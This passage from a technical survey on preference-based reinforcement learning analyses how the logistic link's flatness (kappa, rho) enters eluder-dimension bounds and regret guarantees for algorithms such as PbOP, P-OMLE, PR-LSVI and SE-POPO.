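By the packing lemma, $8b^3$ dimensions are enough, so the number of features is polynomial in the reward range, while the dimension of $\mathcal{P}$ is within a constant factor of $\rho^2$. No bound that is polynomial in the number of features can replace $\rho^2$ by a smaller power of $\rho$. This settles the exponent in the question Li and colleagues described as open, but leaves a gap of polynomial factors. The logistic link produces exponential growth even though its slope, unlike that of the rectified linear unit, is positive everywhere.

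The argument covers a class defined only on anchored comparisons. If the person may also compare items with each other, the range is about $b + 1$, and the length of the same sequence is only about a constant times $\rho$. Whether $\rho^2$ is necessary in that case remains unclear.

Bakhtiari and colleagues published an exponential lower bound for logistic classes in January 2026. They state it for the absolute-value version of the dimension, applied to the expected excess logarithmic loss. For parameters of length up to $S \ge 4$, it contains the factor

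$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\min(\lfloor S \rfloor,\, d-1)}{4300}\right).$$

At $S = 20$ this factor is at most 1.005, so the formula proves exponential growth but gives almost none at realistic ranges. The constant 4,300 is large because the formula has to hold for all $S \ge 4$. For large $S$ and $d > S$, the paper's more general theorem gives an exponent close to $S/40$.

The exponential growth also requires candidates that are far from the truth, such as $r_k$, which predicts an almost certain win for an item that almost always loses. In another result, Bakhtiari and colleagues allow only sequences whose scale, in units of excess loss, is at most $1/(4\kappa)$, and the dimension falls back to order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, up to a logarithm of $S$. This is because each candidate in such a sequence can be chosen so that its score stays within 1 of the true score at every point up to its own. Over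 that distance the logistic slope changes by a factor of at most $e$, so the link is close to linear.

### Few dimensions

The long sequence requires many nearly perpendicular vectors, and a plane can contain only two. A covering argument shows that no other construction can give exponential growth when the number of dimensions is fixed.

Suppose feature differences have length at most 1 and parameters have length at most $B$. The logistic slope is at most 1/4, so a preference probability changes at a rate of at most $B/4$ as the features change. So the difference $h$ between two such probabilities changes at a rate of at most $B/2$.

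Suppose three points of an eluder sequence at scale $\varepsilon' \ge \varepsilon$ lie within distance $\delta$ of each other. At the last of them, $h$ exceeds $\varepsilon'$ for some pair of candidates, so at the other two it exceeds $\varepsilon' - B\delta/2$. If $\delta \le 0.58\,\varepsilon'/B$, these two values are each above $0.7\,\varepsilon'$. More exactly, they are above $0.71\,\varepsilon'$, and two such squares sum to more than $\varepsilon'^2$, which the definition forbids. A cell of diameter $0.58\,\varepsilon/B$ can therefore hold at most two points of the sequence. Since $(1 + 7B/\varepsilon)^d$ cells cover the unit ball,

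$$\dim_E(\mathcal{P}, \varepsilon) \;\le\; 2\left(1 + \frac{7B}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d} .$$

For a fixed $d$, this is polynomial in the range. The next table compares it with the transfer bound for $d = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| Reward range $B$ | Transfer bound | Covering bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 103,000 | 246,000 |
| 10 | 2.6 billion | 983,000 |
| 20 | $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ | 3.9 million |

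At $B = 20$, the transfer bound is too large by a factor of at least several hundred billion. With more features, the covering bound soon becomes useless, exceeding $10^{28}$ at $d = 10$ and $B = 10$. The covering bound is smaller than the transfer bound roughly when $d$ is below $2B/\ln(7B/\varepsilon)$, which is between 5 and 6 for $B = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The exponential lower bound requires a number of dimensions proportional to $B$. The change from polynomial to exponential growth therefore happens when $d$ is roughly proportional to $B$, although the constants leave a wide gap.

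### When only the anchor is available

A class with a large eluder dimension may still be easy to learn. In the example with nearly perpendicular vectors, the difficulty depends on which pairs the learner is allowed to show the person.

A learner that may only compare items with the anchor faces a logistic bandit, in which an item succeeds if the person prefers it to the anchor. In *On the Performance of Thompson Sampling on Logistic Bandits*, Dong, Ma and Van Roy (2019) prove a lower bound for such problems with $N$ actions, each equally likely to be the best. The best action succeeds with probability at least $1 - 1/N$, and every other action with probability at most $1/N$. Any learner's expected regret after $t$ rounds is at least $t/4$, for every $t$ up to $N/2 - 1$. As in the earlier search for one special point, a failure rules out little more than the action just tried.

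The vectors above satisfy these conditions if $N \le e^{b/4}$. With $b = 40$ and 22,026 items, a learner that compares one item with the anchor per round loses at least a quarter of a success per round, on average, for the first 11,012 rounds. The difficulty is finding the one item that wins. The learner doesn't have to repeat each question many times, because a person's answers to these comparisons contain almost no noise.

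Dong and colleagues measure how closely a problem resembles this search by its *fragility dimension*, the size of the largest set of candidates in which the best action for each has less than a 50% chance of success under every other. They show that this dimension can grow exponentially with the number of features if even the best action is not perfectly aligned with its parameter vector. Their construction resembles the one above. One coordinate with a fixed value pushes every score below zero except that of the matching action, as the anchor's reward does here.

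In three dimensions, placing $N$ actions on a circle makes the fragility dimension arbitrarily large as $N$ grows. This is consistent with the covering bound because the scores of neighbouring actions differ by order $1/N^2$, so the slope parameter must grow at least like $N^2$ before one action almost always succeeds and its neighbours almost always fail.

If every possible parameter vector is also available as an action and all have length 1, the fragility dimension is at most $d + 1$, because at most $d + 1$ vectors can have negative inner products with each other. Dong and colleagues claim that Thompson sampling here has regret of order $d\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms, with no dependence on the steepness of the link. Thompson sampling draws a candidate parameter vector at random according to its current probability and picks the action that is best under it. Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez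 and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits* that the proof of this claim combines a bound on one information ratio with a theorem that requires a bound on a different one, and they find the argument for steep links incomplete.

This criticism affects the upper bounds of Dong and colleagues but not their lower bound, whose proof uses neither step. Gouverneur and colleagues' replacement bound can't hold in general either. It omits the fragility dimension and depends only logarithmically on the steepness of the link, so for large $d$ it would imply much less regret than is possible in the search problem. The lower bound still shows that an anchored learner can face an exponentially long search.

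### Comparing two ordinary items

Now let the learner compare any two items. Take $b = 20$ and the 32,768 vectors from the code of length 64, and let $r_j$ be the true reward function. Item $u_j$ has reward 20 and the anchor has reward 10. The inner products in this code are multiples of 1/8, so the ordinary items have rewards of −5, −2.5, 0, 2.5 or 5.

| Comparison | Reward difference | Probability of preferring the first |
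|---|---|---|
| Best item with anchor | 10 | 99.995% |
| Ordinary item with anchor | −15 to −5 | at most 0.7% |
| Two ordinary items | −10 to 10, in steps of 2.5 | 50% for a tie, 92% for a difference of 2.5 |

When the person compares an ordinary item with the anchor, the learner can predict the answer and so learns almost nothing. If the person instead compares two ordinary items, the answer depends on which has the larger inner product with the unknown $u_j$, so it gives information about the direction of $u_j$ even though neither item is good. After enough of these answers, the learner can identify $u_j$ without ever having shown it to the person.

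There are $2^{15}$ candidates and each answer is one bit, so the learner needs at least about 15 comparisons. A rough calculation, which treats the inner products with different candidates as independent, suggests that fewer than 100 comparisons of random pairs identify $u_j$ with 99% probability. A learner that compares items with the anchor would need about 1,500 comparisons, on average, to get the first answer in an item's favour, and that answer would usually be a mistake by the person. The eluder dimension of $\mathcal{P}$ is at least 5,500 in both cases.

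This works because the ordinary items have different rewards. If all inner products between different vectors were equal, the ordinary items would tie, and comparing them would reveal nothing. But at most $d + 1$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions can have equal pairwise inner products, so the inner products in an exponentially large family must vary. In a family much larger than $d$, the average squared inner product can't be much below $1/d$. Ordinary rewards therefore vary by about $b/\sqrt{d}$, and comparisons between them are clearly informative as long as $d$ is not much larger than $b^2$. That condition holds here, since $d$ is 64 and $b^2$ is 400.

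For larger $d$, the answers are closer to coin flips, but the learner still avoids the exponential search. With random vectors, one answer provides information of order $b^2/d$, and identifying one of $N$ candidates requires information of order $\log N$, so the learner needs on the order of $(d/b^2)\log N$ comparisons. In the example that nearly attains $\rho^2$, $d$ is about $8b^3$ and $\log N$ is about $b$, so the learner needs on the order of $b^2$ comparisons. The eluder sequence in the same example has about $e^{b-2}/4$ members, or 16 million for $b = 20$.

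The learner may not get such help when rewards are nonlinear. In the earlier class with one special point among $N$, ordinary items always tie, so the large dimension does reflect a hard problem.

Allowing more pairs never lowers the eluder dimension, but it can make learning much easier, as it did with the code vectors. Dong and colleagues found the same effect in logistic bandits, where removing actions can make a problem harder. In their example, the removed actions are never needed to reach the original choices, but each is the best action for one of the parameter vectors. Removing them raises the fragility dimension from at most 4 to $N$. The learner benefits from pairs that provide information even when neither option is good. The 2025 exploration method of Chen and colleagues is one attempt to choose pairs well.

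The best achievable error also differs from what one would expect from the dimension. Liu and colleagues prove that a learner that recommends a single action after $T$ rounds of a logistic bandit has error at least of order $d/\sqrt{\kappa_* T}$, where $\kappa_*$ is the reciprocal of the slope at the best action, and they give an algorithm that matches this rate up to logarithms. The leading rate does not depend on the worst-case constant $\kappa$. The exponential dimension of a single rectified linear unit can likewise be "overly pessimistic", according to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), because a different algorithm achieves a better guarantee.

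## Where kappa enters the regret bounds

Some regret bounds for preference learning contain $\kappa$ and others don't, even when they cover the same Bradley–Terry problem. Most of this difference comes from where the proof counts the effect of the link function. If the proof measures both the function class and the learner's losses in probabilities, the effect is part of the eluder dimension. If it measures both in rewards, it needs $\kappa$ to convert errors in probability into errors in reward.

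### Preference regret and reward regret

Suppose the best option has reward $\Delta$ more than the option the learner chose. The learner's *reward regret* for that round is $\Delta$. Its *preference regret* is $\sigma(\Delta) - 1/2$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\sigma(\Delta)$ is the probability that a person would pick the best option over the chosen one. Preference regret is about $\Delta/4$ when $\Delta$ is small and approaches 1/2 as $\Delta$ grows.

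Converting preference regret into reward regret is cheap. The logistic curve bends downwards to the right of zero, so the ratio of preference regret to reward regret is smallest at $\Delta = B$, which gives

$$\Delta \;\le\; \frac{B}{\sigma(B) - 1/2}\,\big(\sigma(\Delta) - 1/2\big).$$

The factor in front is 10.1 for $B = 5$ and 20.0 for $B = 10$, or roughly $2B$, which is far below $\kappa$ because regret is always measured from a tie, where the curve is steepest. An estimation error can lie anywhere on the curve, including the flat part, so converting it can introduce a factor of $\kappa$.

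This conversion requires each option to have a fixed reward. If outcomes are random, the policy that wins most comparisons may not earn the most on average. Suppose policy $a$ earns 10 with probability 0.4 and −2 with probability 0.6, while policy $b$ always earns 0. Policy $a$ earns 2.8 more on average, but a person prefers $b$ in 53% of comparisons. A learner that settles on $b$ has no preference regret but loses an average of 2.8 in reward per round.

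Chen and colleagues define regret in terms of preferences and assume that some policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. Wang and colleagues point out that such a policy, the game-theoretic solution called the von Neumann winner, always exists if policies may randomize. They add that under a reward-based preference model with deterministic transitions, this policy also has the highest reward.

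### PbOP and the dimension of the preference class

The algorithm of Chen and colleagues is called Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP). In each of $K$ episodes it runs two policies and asks a person which of the two resulting trajectories is better. It fits a preference function $\hat p_k$ to the earlier answers by least squares, and keeps every function $p$ in the preference class that satisfies

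$$\sum_{t<k}\big(\hat p_k(\tau_{t,1},\tau_{t,2}) - p(\tau_{t,1},\tau_{t,2})\big)^2 \le \beta.$$

The threshold is $\beta = 8\log(2KN/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability and $N$ is a covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class to within $1/K$. For each pair of trajectories, the *bonus* $b_k$ is the largest disagreement between any two remaining functions.

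PbOP then keeps the policies that might still be the best, meaning those whose estimated chance of winning, plus the bonus, is at least 1/2 against every other policy. From these, it runs the pair with the largest expected bonus.

Algorithms of this type usually learn the transitions by predicting the value of the next state, but comparisons don't reveal values. PbOP instead predicts whichever function of the next state the remaining transition models disagree about most, and adds the size of that disagreement to the bonus.

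The proof is easiest to follow when the transitions are known. Let $\pi$ be one of the two policies that PbOP runs and $\pi^*$ the best policy.

1. Since $\pi$ passed the test against $\pi^*$, the estimated probability that $\pi^*$ wins exceeds 1/2 by at most the bonus of the pair $(\pi, \pi^*)$.
2. The true preference function is still in the confidence set with high probability, so the true probability exceeds the estimate by at most the same bonus. The preference regret of $\pi$ is therefore at most twice the bonus of $(\pi, \pi^*)$.
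3. The best policy also passes the test, so PbOP could have run $\pi$ against $\pi^*$. It chose the pair with the largest bonus, so the bonus of $(\pi, \pi^*)$ is no larger than that of the chosen pair.

The two policies together lose at most four times the bonus of the chosen pair. (The printed proof has a factor of two at this point, which doesn't affect the order of the result.) The bonus is the width of the confidence set, and Russo and Van Roy's bound on the number of wide rounds limits the sum of the widths to order $\sqrt{\dim_E(\mathcal P, 1/K)\,\beta K}$. With unknown transitions, Theorem 4.1 of Chen and colleagues gives

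$$\text{preference regret} \le \tilde O\Big(\sqrt{d_{\text{tr}} H K \log (N_{\text{tr}}/\delta)} + \sqrt{\dim_E(\mathcal P, 1/K)\, K \log (N/\delta)}\Big),$$

where $d_{\text{tr}}$ and $N_{\text{tr}}$ are the eluder dimension and covering number for the transitions, and $\tilde O$ hides logarithms and constants.

This proof doesn't use the link, so $\kappa$ appears only when we bound the dimension for a particular model. If rewards are linear in $d$ features, the dimension of $\mathcal P$ is at most of order $d\rho^2$ and $\log N$ is of order $d$, again up to logarithms. The second term is then of order $\rho d\sqrt K$, which equals $\kappa d\sqrt K/4$ for the logistic link.

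Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $d\sqrt K$ and call their algorithm near-optimal for linear preferences. "Linear" here means that the comparison probability itself is linear in the features, which makes $\rho = 1$. Their proof starts from a problem in which each trajectory gets a yes or no label. To compare two trajectories, it prefers the one labeled yes and tosses a fair coin if the labels agree. If the two trajectories get a yes with probabilities $g_1$ and $g_2$, the first wins with probability $(g_1 - g_2 + 1)/2$, which is linear in $g_1 - g_2$. The lower bound therefore doesn't show whether regret under a logistic link must include a factor of $\rho$.

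### P-OMLE and the conversion into rewards

Wang and colleagues keep everything in reward units. Their algorithm, P-OMLE, adapts an existing method called optimistic maximum likelihood estimation to preferences. It first runs an arbitrary policy to get an anchor trajectory $\tau^0$, and then repeats three steps for $T$ rounds:

1. Among all remaining reward functions $r$, transition models and policies, it finds the combination with the highest predicted value minus $r(\tau^0)$. Subtracting $r(\tau^0)$ removes the constant that comparisons can't determine.
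2. It runs that policy and asks a person to compare the resulting trajectory with $\tau^0$. It also runs some exploration policies to learn the transitions.
3. It discards every reward function whose log-likelihood on the answers so far is more than $\beta_{\mathcal R}$ below the best one, and treats transition models the same way.

For a finite reward class, $\beta_{\mathcal R}$ is of order $\ln(|\mathcal R|T/\delta)$. Theorem 8 bounds the reward regret by

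$$2H\,\xi \;+\; O\!\left(\frac{H}{\alpha}\sqrt{\dim_E(\overline{\mathcal R}, 1/\sqrt T)\; T\, \beta_{\mathcal R}}\right).$$

The term $\xi$ is the cost of learning the transitions. It doesn't contain $\alpha$ because the learner sees the states directly.

The proof uses optimism to replace the regret with the difference between predicted and true values. Apart from the transitions, what remains is the error of the current reward function $r^t$ relative to the anchor,

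$$e_t(\tau) = \big[r^t(\tau) - r^t(\tau^0)\big] - \big[r^*(\tau) - r^*(\tau^0)\big].$$

The likelihood test only guarantees that $r^t$ predicted the earlier answers well. Lemma D.1 expresses this as a bound of order $\beta_{\mathcal R}$ on the summed squared errors in probability. The eluder dimension of $\overline{\mathcal R}$ requires squared errors in reward, and dividing by the smallest slope provides them:

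$$\sum_{i<t} e_t(\tau^i)^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha^2}\sum_{i<t}\Big(\sigma\big(r^t(\tau^i) - r^t(\tau^0)\big) - \sigma\big(r^*(\tau^i) - r^*(\tau^0)\big)\Big)^2 \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{\beta_{\mathcal R}}{\alpha^2}\right).$$

The factor $\kappa = 1/\alpha$ enters at this step. The printed proof omits the step, and $1/\alpha$ first appears in its last line. Wang and colleagues write out the same conversion for P2R, their method for turning comparisons into reward labels. After this conversion, the usual counting argument bounds the sum of the errors $|e_t(\tau^t)|$ over all rounds, which gives the second term of the theorem.

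The factor $H$ in front of $1/\alpha$ seems unnecessary. If past squared errors are at most of order $\kappa^2\beta_{\mathcal R}$, the counting argument gives the term $\kappa\sqrt{\dim_E(\overline{\mathcal R}, 1/\sqrt T)\,T\beta_{\mathcal R}}$. The reward range appears only in two other terms without $\kappa$, one proportional to $H$ times the dimension and the other to $H\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}$.

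For an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$, the second term of Theorem 8 requires a number of comparisons of order

$$\frac{H^2\,\dim_E(\overline{\mathcal R})\,\ln|\mathcal R|}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The regret in Theorem 8 counts only the newly chosen policy, while PbOP's regret counts both policies in each comparison. If P-OMLE's regret also counted both, it would grow in proportion to $T$ unless its anchor were as good as the best policy.

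### The same linear problem under both analyses

Suppose the transitions are deterministic and known, the rewards are linear in $d$ features, the link is logistic and the reward range is $H$. The transition terms then vanish from the bounds in both theorems. Let $D$ be the eluder dimension of the rewards and $L$ the logarithm of the size of the class. We can use $D$ for the dimensions of both $\mathcal D$ and $\overline{\mathcal R}$ because, for linear rewards, both are of order $d$ up to logarithms. Each bound is then a multiplier times $\sqrt{DLT}$, and the table lists the multipliers without absolute constants.

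| Bound | Multiplier | $H = 5$ | $H = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PbOP, preference regret | $\rho$ | 38 | 5,507 |
| PbOP, converted to reward regret | $\rho H/(\sigma(H) - 1/2)$ | 381 | 110,000 |
| Theorem 8 as stated, reward regret | $\kappa H$ | 752 | 220,000 |
| Theorem 8 without the extra $H$ | $\kappa$ | 150 | 22,000 |

When both bounds are in reward units, PbOP's multiplier is half that of Theorem 8 as stated, a difference smaller than the constants the table leaves out. PbOP's bound looks much better before this conversion because $\kappa$ doesn't appear in it. In the first analysis, the flat part of the link increases the bound through a factor of $\rho^2$ in the dimension, and the regret contains the square root of that dimension. In the second, it increases the bound through $1/\alpha$.

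A reader who combines the two can easily count the link twice. One way is to multiply PbOP's bound, which already includes $\rho$, by $\kappa$ to get reward regret. This gives about 5,700 instead of 381 for $H=5$, and 121 million instead of 110,000 for $H=10$. Using the dimension of $\mathcal P$ in Theorem 8 is the same mistake, because the theorem already contains $1/\alpha$ and needs the dimension of $\overline{\mathcal R}$.

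The two analyses can differ a lot when there are few options. With 100 options, the dimension of $\mathcal P$ is at most 4,950, the number of distinct pairs. PbOP's multiplier for $\sqrt{LT}$ is then at most about 70, or 1,400 after the conversion to reward regret at $H = 10$. In Theorem 8, $\kappa$ is outside the dimension, so the number of pairs does not cap it. Even with $D = 10$ and without the extra $H$, the theorem's multiplier for $\sqrt{LT}$ is about 70,000. Using the dimension of $\mathcal P$ is therefore safer when the transfer inequality is loose, provided that outcomes are deterministic or preference regret is the target.

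### Why the number of comparisons contains kappa squared

Theorem 8 requires a number of comparisons proportional to $\kappa^2$, although Fisher information suggests only $\kappa$. As with Hoeffding's inequality for a single pair, the extra factor arises because unweighted squared error doesn't account for the low variance of near-certain answers. An error of 0.001 is much easier to detect when the true probability is 0.999 than when it is 0.5, because at 0.999 it either doubles the predicted rate of the less likely answer or reduces it to zero.

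Likelihood does take this into account. A suitable measure is the squared Hellinger distance between two yes-or-no answers with probabilities $p$ and $q$,

$$h^2(p,q) = 1 - \sqrt{pq} - \sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}.$$

For reward differences of 5 and 4.9, the squared difference in probability is $4.9\times10^{-7}$, while $h^2$ is $8.7\times 10^{-6}$, about 18 times as large.

This makes it possible to remove one factor of $\kappa$ from the analysis of P-OMLE without changing the algorithm. When a candidate predicts $q$ and the truth is $p$, the square root of the likelihood ratio $q/p$ for one answer has expected value $1 - h^2$, which is at most $e^{-h^2}$. These factors multiply over successive answers, even if the learner chooses its questions as it goes. By Markov's inequality, with high probability every reward function that passes the likelihood test satisfies

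$$\sum_{i<t} h_i^2 \;\le\; \tfrac12\beta_{\mathcal R} + \ln(|\mathcal R|T/\delta),$$

where $h_i^2$ is the distance between its prediction and the truth for comparison $i$.

The logistic link has a convenient formula for this distance. If $p = \sigma(a)$ and $q = \sigma(b)$, the two square roots in the definition add up to $\cosh\frac{a+b}{4}$ divided by $\sqrt{\cosh\frac a2\cosh\frac b2}$. Since $1 - c \ge (1-c^2)/2$ for any number $c$, it follows that

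$$h^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\sinh^2\!\big(\frac{a-b}{4}\big)}{2\cosh\frac a2\cosh\frac b2} \;\ge\; \frac{(a-b)^2}{8\kappa},$$

where the last step uses $\sinh^2 x \ge x^2$ and $\kappa = 4\cosh^2(B/2)$. The past squared reward errors therefore sum to at most order $\kappa\beta_{\mathcal R}$ instead of $\kappa^2\beta_{\mathcal R}$. The multiplier in the table falls from $\kappa$ to $\sqrt\kappa$, which is 12 for $H = 5$ and 148 for $H = 10$.

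The effect on the number of comparisons is larger. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring the dimension, $\ln|\mathcal R|$ and constants, Theorem 8 as stated requires 57 million comparisons at $H=5$ and 4.9 trillion at $H=10$. The Hellinger argument reduces these to 15,000 and 2.2 million, the same as the earlier estimates for a single pair. The number still grows exponentially in $H$, but the exponent is half as large.

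PbOP can't benefit from this as it stands, because least squares weights every answer equally. If it used a likelihood test instead, one could measure the preference class on the scale $\arcsin\sqrt p$, where ordinary distances behave like Hellinger distances. The slope of $\arcsin\sqrt{\sigma(z)}$ is $\frac12\sqrt{\sigma'(z)}$, so the ratio of the largest to the smallest slope is $\sqrt\rho$. The transfer inequality then multiplies the dimension by about $\rho$ instead of $\rho^2$, and the preference regret by $\sqrt\rho$ instead of $\rho$.

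### Rewards between 0 and 1

Some papers seem to avoid the problem altogether. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* uses a Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and 1, so $\kappa$ and $\rho$ are small constants.

With a fixed logistic link, this assumption means that no response can win more than 73.1% of its comparisons against another. If people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one 99% of the time, the reward difference is 4.6 and the assumption is false. Rescaling the rewards doesn't help, because people still prefer the correct answer 99% of the time.

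The paper's objective also penalizes moving away from a reference policy, and this penalty is another place where the reward range reappears after rescaling. The penalty has strength $1/\eta$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy makes any response at most $e^\eta$ times as likely as the reference policy does, and the paper's regret bound for general preferences contains this factor. Dividing Bradley–Terry rewards with range $B$ by $B$ requires multiplying $\eta$ by $B$ to keep the best policy unchanged. The limit on the likelihood ratio is then $e^{\eta B}$ in terms of the original $\eta$.

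With a linear link, normalizing the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 reduces $\kappa$ only by a factor of $H$. A line that covers reward differences from $-H$ to $H$ has slope $1/(2H)$, so $\kappa = 2H$ before normalization and $2$ after. With the logistic link, the reduction is exponential in $H$.

Wu and Sun assume that the feature vector of a whole trajectory has length at most 1. They explain that for problems with finitely many states and actions, one can always satisfy this assumption by dividing the features by $H$ and multiplying the bound on the parameters by $H$. This rescaling leaves the possible rewards and $\kappa$ unchanged, so the assumption does not limit the reward range in these problems.

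### Randomized algorithms

PbOP and P-OMLE both have to search over policies and confidence sets, which usually takes too much computation to be practical. Wu and Sun replace the search with random noise. Their first algorithm, PR-LSVI, which is for linear problems, computes the most likely reward parameters given the answers so far and adds Gaussian noise that is larger in directions where it has less data. It adds noise to its estimates of future value in the same way. It then runs the policy that is best under these noisy estimates and compares the resulting trajectory with one from the previous round's policy. Since each policy serves once as the new one and once as the old one, both sides of the comparison have essentially the same total regret, and the fixed loss from an anchor disappears.

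They measure regret in reward units and bound the link's slope above and below. They report that their regret bounds depend polynomially on $\kappa$ but only logarithmically on the reciprocal of the largest slope. The transfer inequality is similarly asymmetric, since the largest slope by itself affects only the resolution. For the logistic link, a polynomial dependence on $\kappa$ is still exponential in $H$.

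PR-LSVI also queries for feedback only when its uncertainty estimate is high enough. To compute this estimate, it draws two reward parameters from its noise distribution and measures the average gap between their values for the reward difference between the two trajectories. Wu and Sun describe this as uncertainty about the preference, but it is measured in units of reward. If the two values are typically 9 and 10, the gap is 1, although the predicted preference probability changes only from 99.988% to 99.995%. With a threshold below 1, the algorithm would query a comparison whose outcome it can predict almost perfectly. PbOP's bonus would be tiny for this pair because it is measured in probability.

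For nonlinear rewards, Wu and Sun use Thompson sampling over both reward functions and transition models. They bound the average regret when the true reward function and transition model are drawn from a known prior. They assume that both classes have a small $\ell_1$ eluder dimension, which is defined with absolute rather than squared errors.

The $\ell_1$ and usual eluder dimensions give regret bounds with the same dependence on the link, although the $\ell_1$ version changes the multiplier in the transfer inequality from about $\rho^2$ to about $\rho$. Suppose the past squared errors in probability sum to at most $\beta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the past absolute errors then sum to at most $\sqrt{\beta T}$. The counting argument for absolute differences gives a total error of order $\dim_1(\mathcal P)\sqrt{\beta T}$ up to a logarithm, where $\dim_1$ is the $\ell_1$ dimension.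 The usual argument gives $\sqrt{\dim_E(\mathcal P)\,\beta T}$. The first dimension contributes a factor of $\rho$, and the second contributes $\sqrt{\rho^2}=\rho$. In reward units, both arguments contain one factor of $\kappa$. The $\ell_1$ dimension is still useful because it can be much smaller for some classes.

### Comparing single steps

Another complexity measure, the Bellman–eluder dimension, applies to functions that predict the total future reward from a state and an action. Wang and colleagues use it for comparisons between single steps, where a person judges one state and action against another. They combine P2R with GOLF, an existing optimistic algorithm for problems in which this dimension, $d_{\text{BE}}$, is small. The result needs

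$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d_{\text{BE}}H^4\ln|\mathcal F|}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\text{ episodes and } \tilde O\!\left(\frac{d_{\text{BE}}\dim_E(\overline{\mathcal R})^2H^2}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}\right)\text{ comparisons},$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the class of value functions. The link has no effect on the number of episodes, because GOLF works with reward labels and P2R has already made them accurate enough. The whole cost of the link falls on the person who answers the questions, and it is again $\kappa^2$.

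For single-step comparisons, $\kappa^2$ is much smaller than the value obtained by taking $\alpha$ from the general assumption, which bounds the slope for differences between $-H$ and $H$. Single steps have rewards between 0 and 1, so their differences lie between −1 and 1. If the same logistic link describes these judgments, $\kappa^2$ is 26 for any $H$, compared with 485 million for whole trajectories of ten steps.

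## Avoiding the exponential factor by choosing what to compare

The constant $\kappa$ describes the comparison where the logistic link is flattest, but a learner that chooses its own pairs can avoid that comparison. When two options have similar rewards, the link's slope is close to 1/4. In 2023, Wang and colleagues conjectured that a local slope could replace the global minimum $\alpha$ in their bounds. A year later, Xie and colleagues, who introduced an exploration method called XPO, guessed that an exponential dependence on the reward range might be unavoidable. In 2025, Chen and colleagues responded with an algorithm whose bound is polynomial in the range, although its assumptions allow an exponential factor elsewhere.

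### Local slopes in logistic bandits

The second derivative of the logistic function is $\sigma'' = \sigma'(1-2\sigma)$, so $|\sigma''| \le \sigma'$ everywhere. This property, called self-concordance, has two useful consequences:

$$\sigma'(z+u) \ge e^{-|u|}\,\sigma'(z), \qquad |\sigma'(z+u)-\sigma'(z)| \le |\sigma(z+u)-\sigma(z)|.$$

A step of one unit changes the slope by a factor of at most $e$, and the slope never changes by more than the probability does.

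Faury and colleagues used self-concordance for logistic bandits, where regret is the shortfall in the probability of success. Let $z_t$ be the true score of the action chosen in round $t$ and $e_t$ the error in its estimated score. Up to constants, the regret in that round is at most

$$\sigma'(z_t)\,|e_t| + e_t^2 .$$

Their confidence set weights each past observation by the slope of the curve there, which is the observation's Fisher information. An action on the flat part of the curve provides little information, so $e_t$ may be large, but the first term multiplies $e_t$ by the same small slope. These effects offset each other, so the first terms add up to order $d\sqrt T$ without $\kappa$. The second terms contain $\kappa$ but grow only logarithmically with $T$. The total is of order $d\sqrt T + \kappa d^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

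A lower-order term can still dominate for a long time. With $d = 10$ and $\kappa = 22{,}028$, $\kappa d^2$ is larger than $d\sqrt T$ until $T$ reaches about 49 billion.

Abeille and colleagues sharpened the leading term by showing that the first terms add up to order $d\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma'(z_t)}$. By the second inequality above, the sum under the root exceeds $T/\kappa_*$ by at most the regret, where $1/\kappa_*$ is the slope at the best action. The leading term is therefore $d\sqrt{T/\kappa_*}$, and they prove a matching lower bound.

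With comparisons, the relevant slope is the one at the pair that the learner eventually settles on. For a reward difference $\Delta$,

$$\sigma'(\Delta) = \frac14 - \Big(\sigma(\Delta)-\frac12\Big)^2 .$$

If the better option wins 60% of the time, the slope is 0.24. For two options that are both nearly optimal, $\Delta$ is close to zero and the slope is close to 1/4, so $\kappa_*$ is about 4 for any reward range.

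This doesn't help a learner whose anchor is fixed and bad. P-OMLE can have such an anchor because it takes its anchor from an arbitrary policy. The learner doesn't know any good options at the start, so the comparator has to improve as the learner does.

### An opponent that improves

Chen and colleagues' 2025 algorithm, SE-POPO, trains a policy to respond to prompts. In each round, the current policy writes one response and a second policy, the *sampler*, writes the other. The first sampler is the reference policy. After $T$ rounds, the policy learned so far becomes the new sampler.

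Within each interval, a subroutine called POPO minimizes a preference regret that depends on the sampler. If $y^*$ is the best response, $y$ the learner's and $y'$ the sampler's, the regret is

$$\Pr(y^* \succ y') - \Pr(y \succ y').$$

Suppose $y^*$ has reward 10 and $y$ has reward 6. Against a sampler response with reward 0, $y^*$ wins 99.995% of the time and $y$ wins 99.75%, so the regret is 0.0024. Against a better sampler response, with reward 5.5, they win 98.9% and 62.2% of the time, so the same reward gap produces about 150 times as much regret.

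POPO explores by adding a bonus to the log-likelihood when it fits the reward function. For a candidate $r$, the bonus is proportional to the probability under $r$ that the optimal policy for $r$ beats the sampler. Earlier methods base the bonus on the predicted reward itself. Raising a response's estimated advantage over the sampler's response from 9 to 10 adds 1 to a reward-based bonus but only 0.00008 to the win probability. POPO's bonus therefore increases very little with optimism about differences that comparisons with the sampler can't reveal.

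Chen and colleagues prove that POPO's preference regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{dT\log|\mathcal R|}$, up to logarithms and a regularization term. Here $d$ is the number of features in a linear model of the preference probabilities. To convert this into reward, they show that whenever $y$ is at most one unit better than $y'$,

$$r(y^*) - r(y) \le 20R_{\max}\big[\Pr(y^*\succ y') - \Pr(y \succ y')\big],$$

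where $R_{\max}$ is the reward range. The proof has three cases:

- If $y^*$ beats $y'$ more than 80% of the time, the bracket is at least 1/20, because $y$ wins at most 73.1%. The reward gap can't exceed $R_{\max}$, so the inequality holds.
- If $y$ beats $y'$ less than 45% of the time, the bracket is again at least 1/20, because $y^*$ wins at least half its comparisons.
- Otherwise, both reward differences from $y'$ lie between −0.5 and 1.5. The slope there is above 1/20, so the mean value theorem gives the result.

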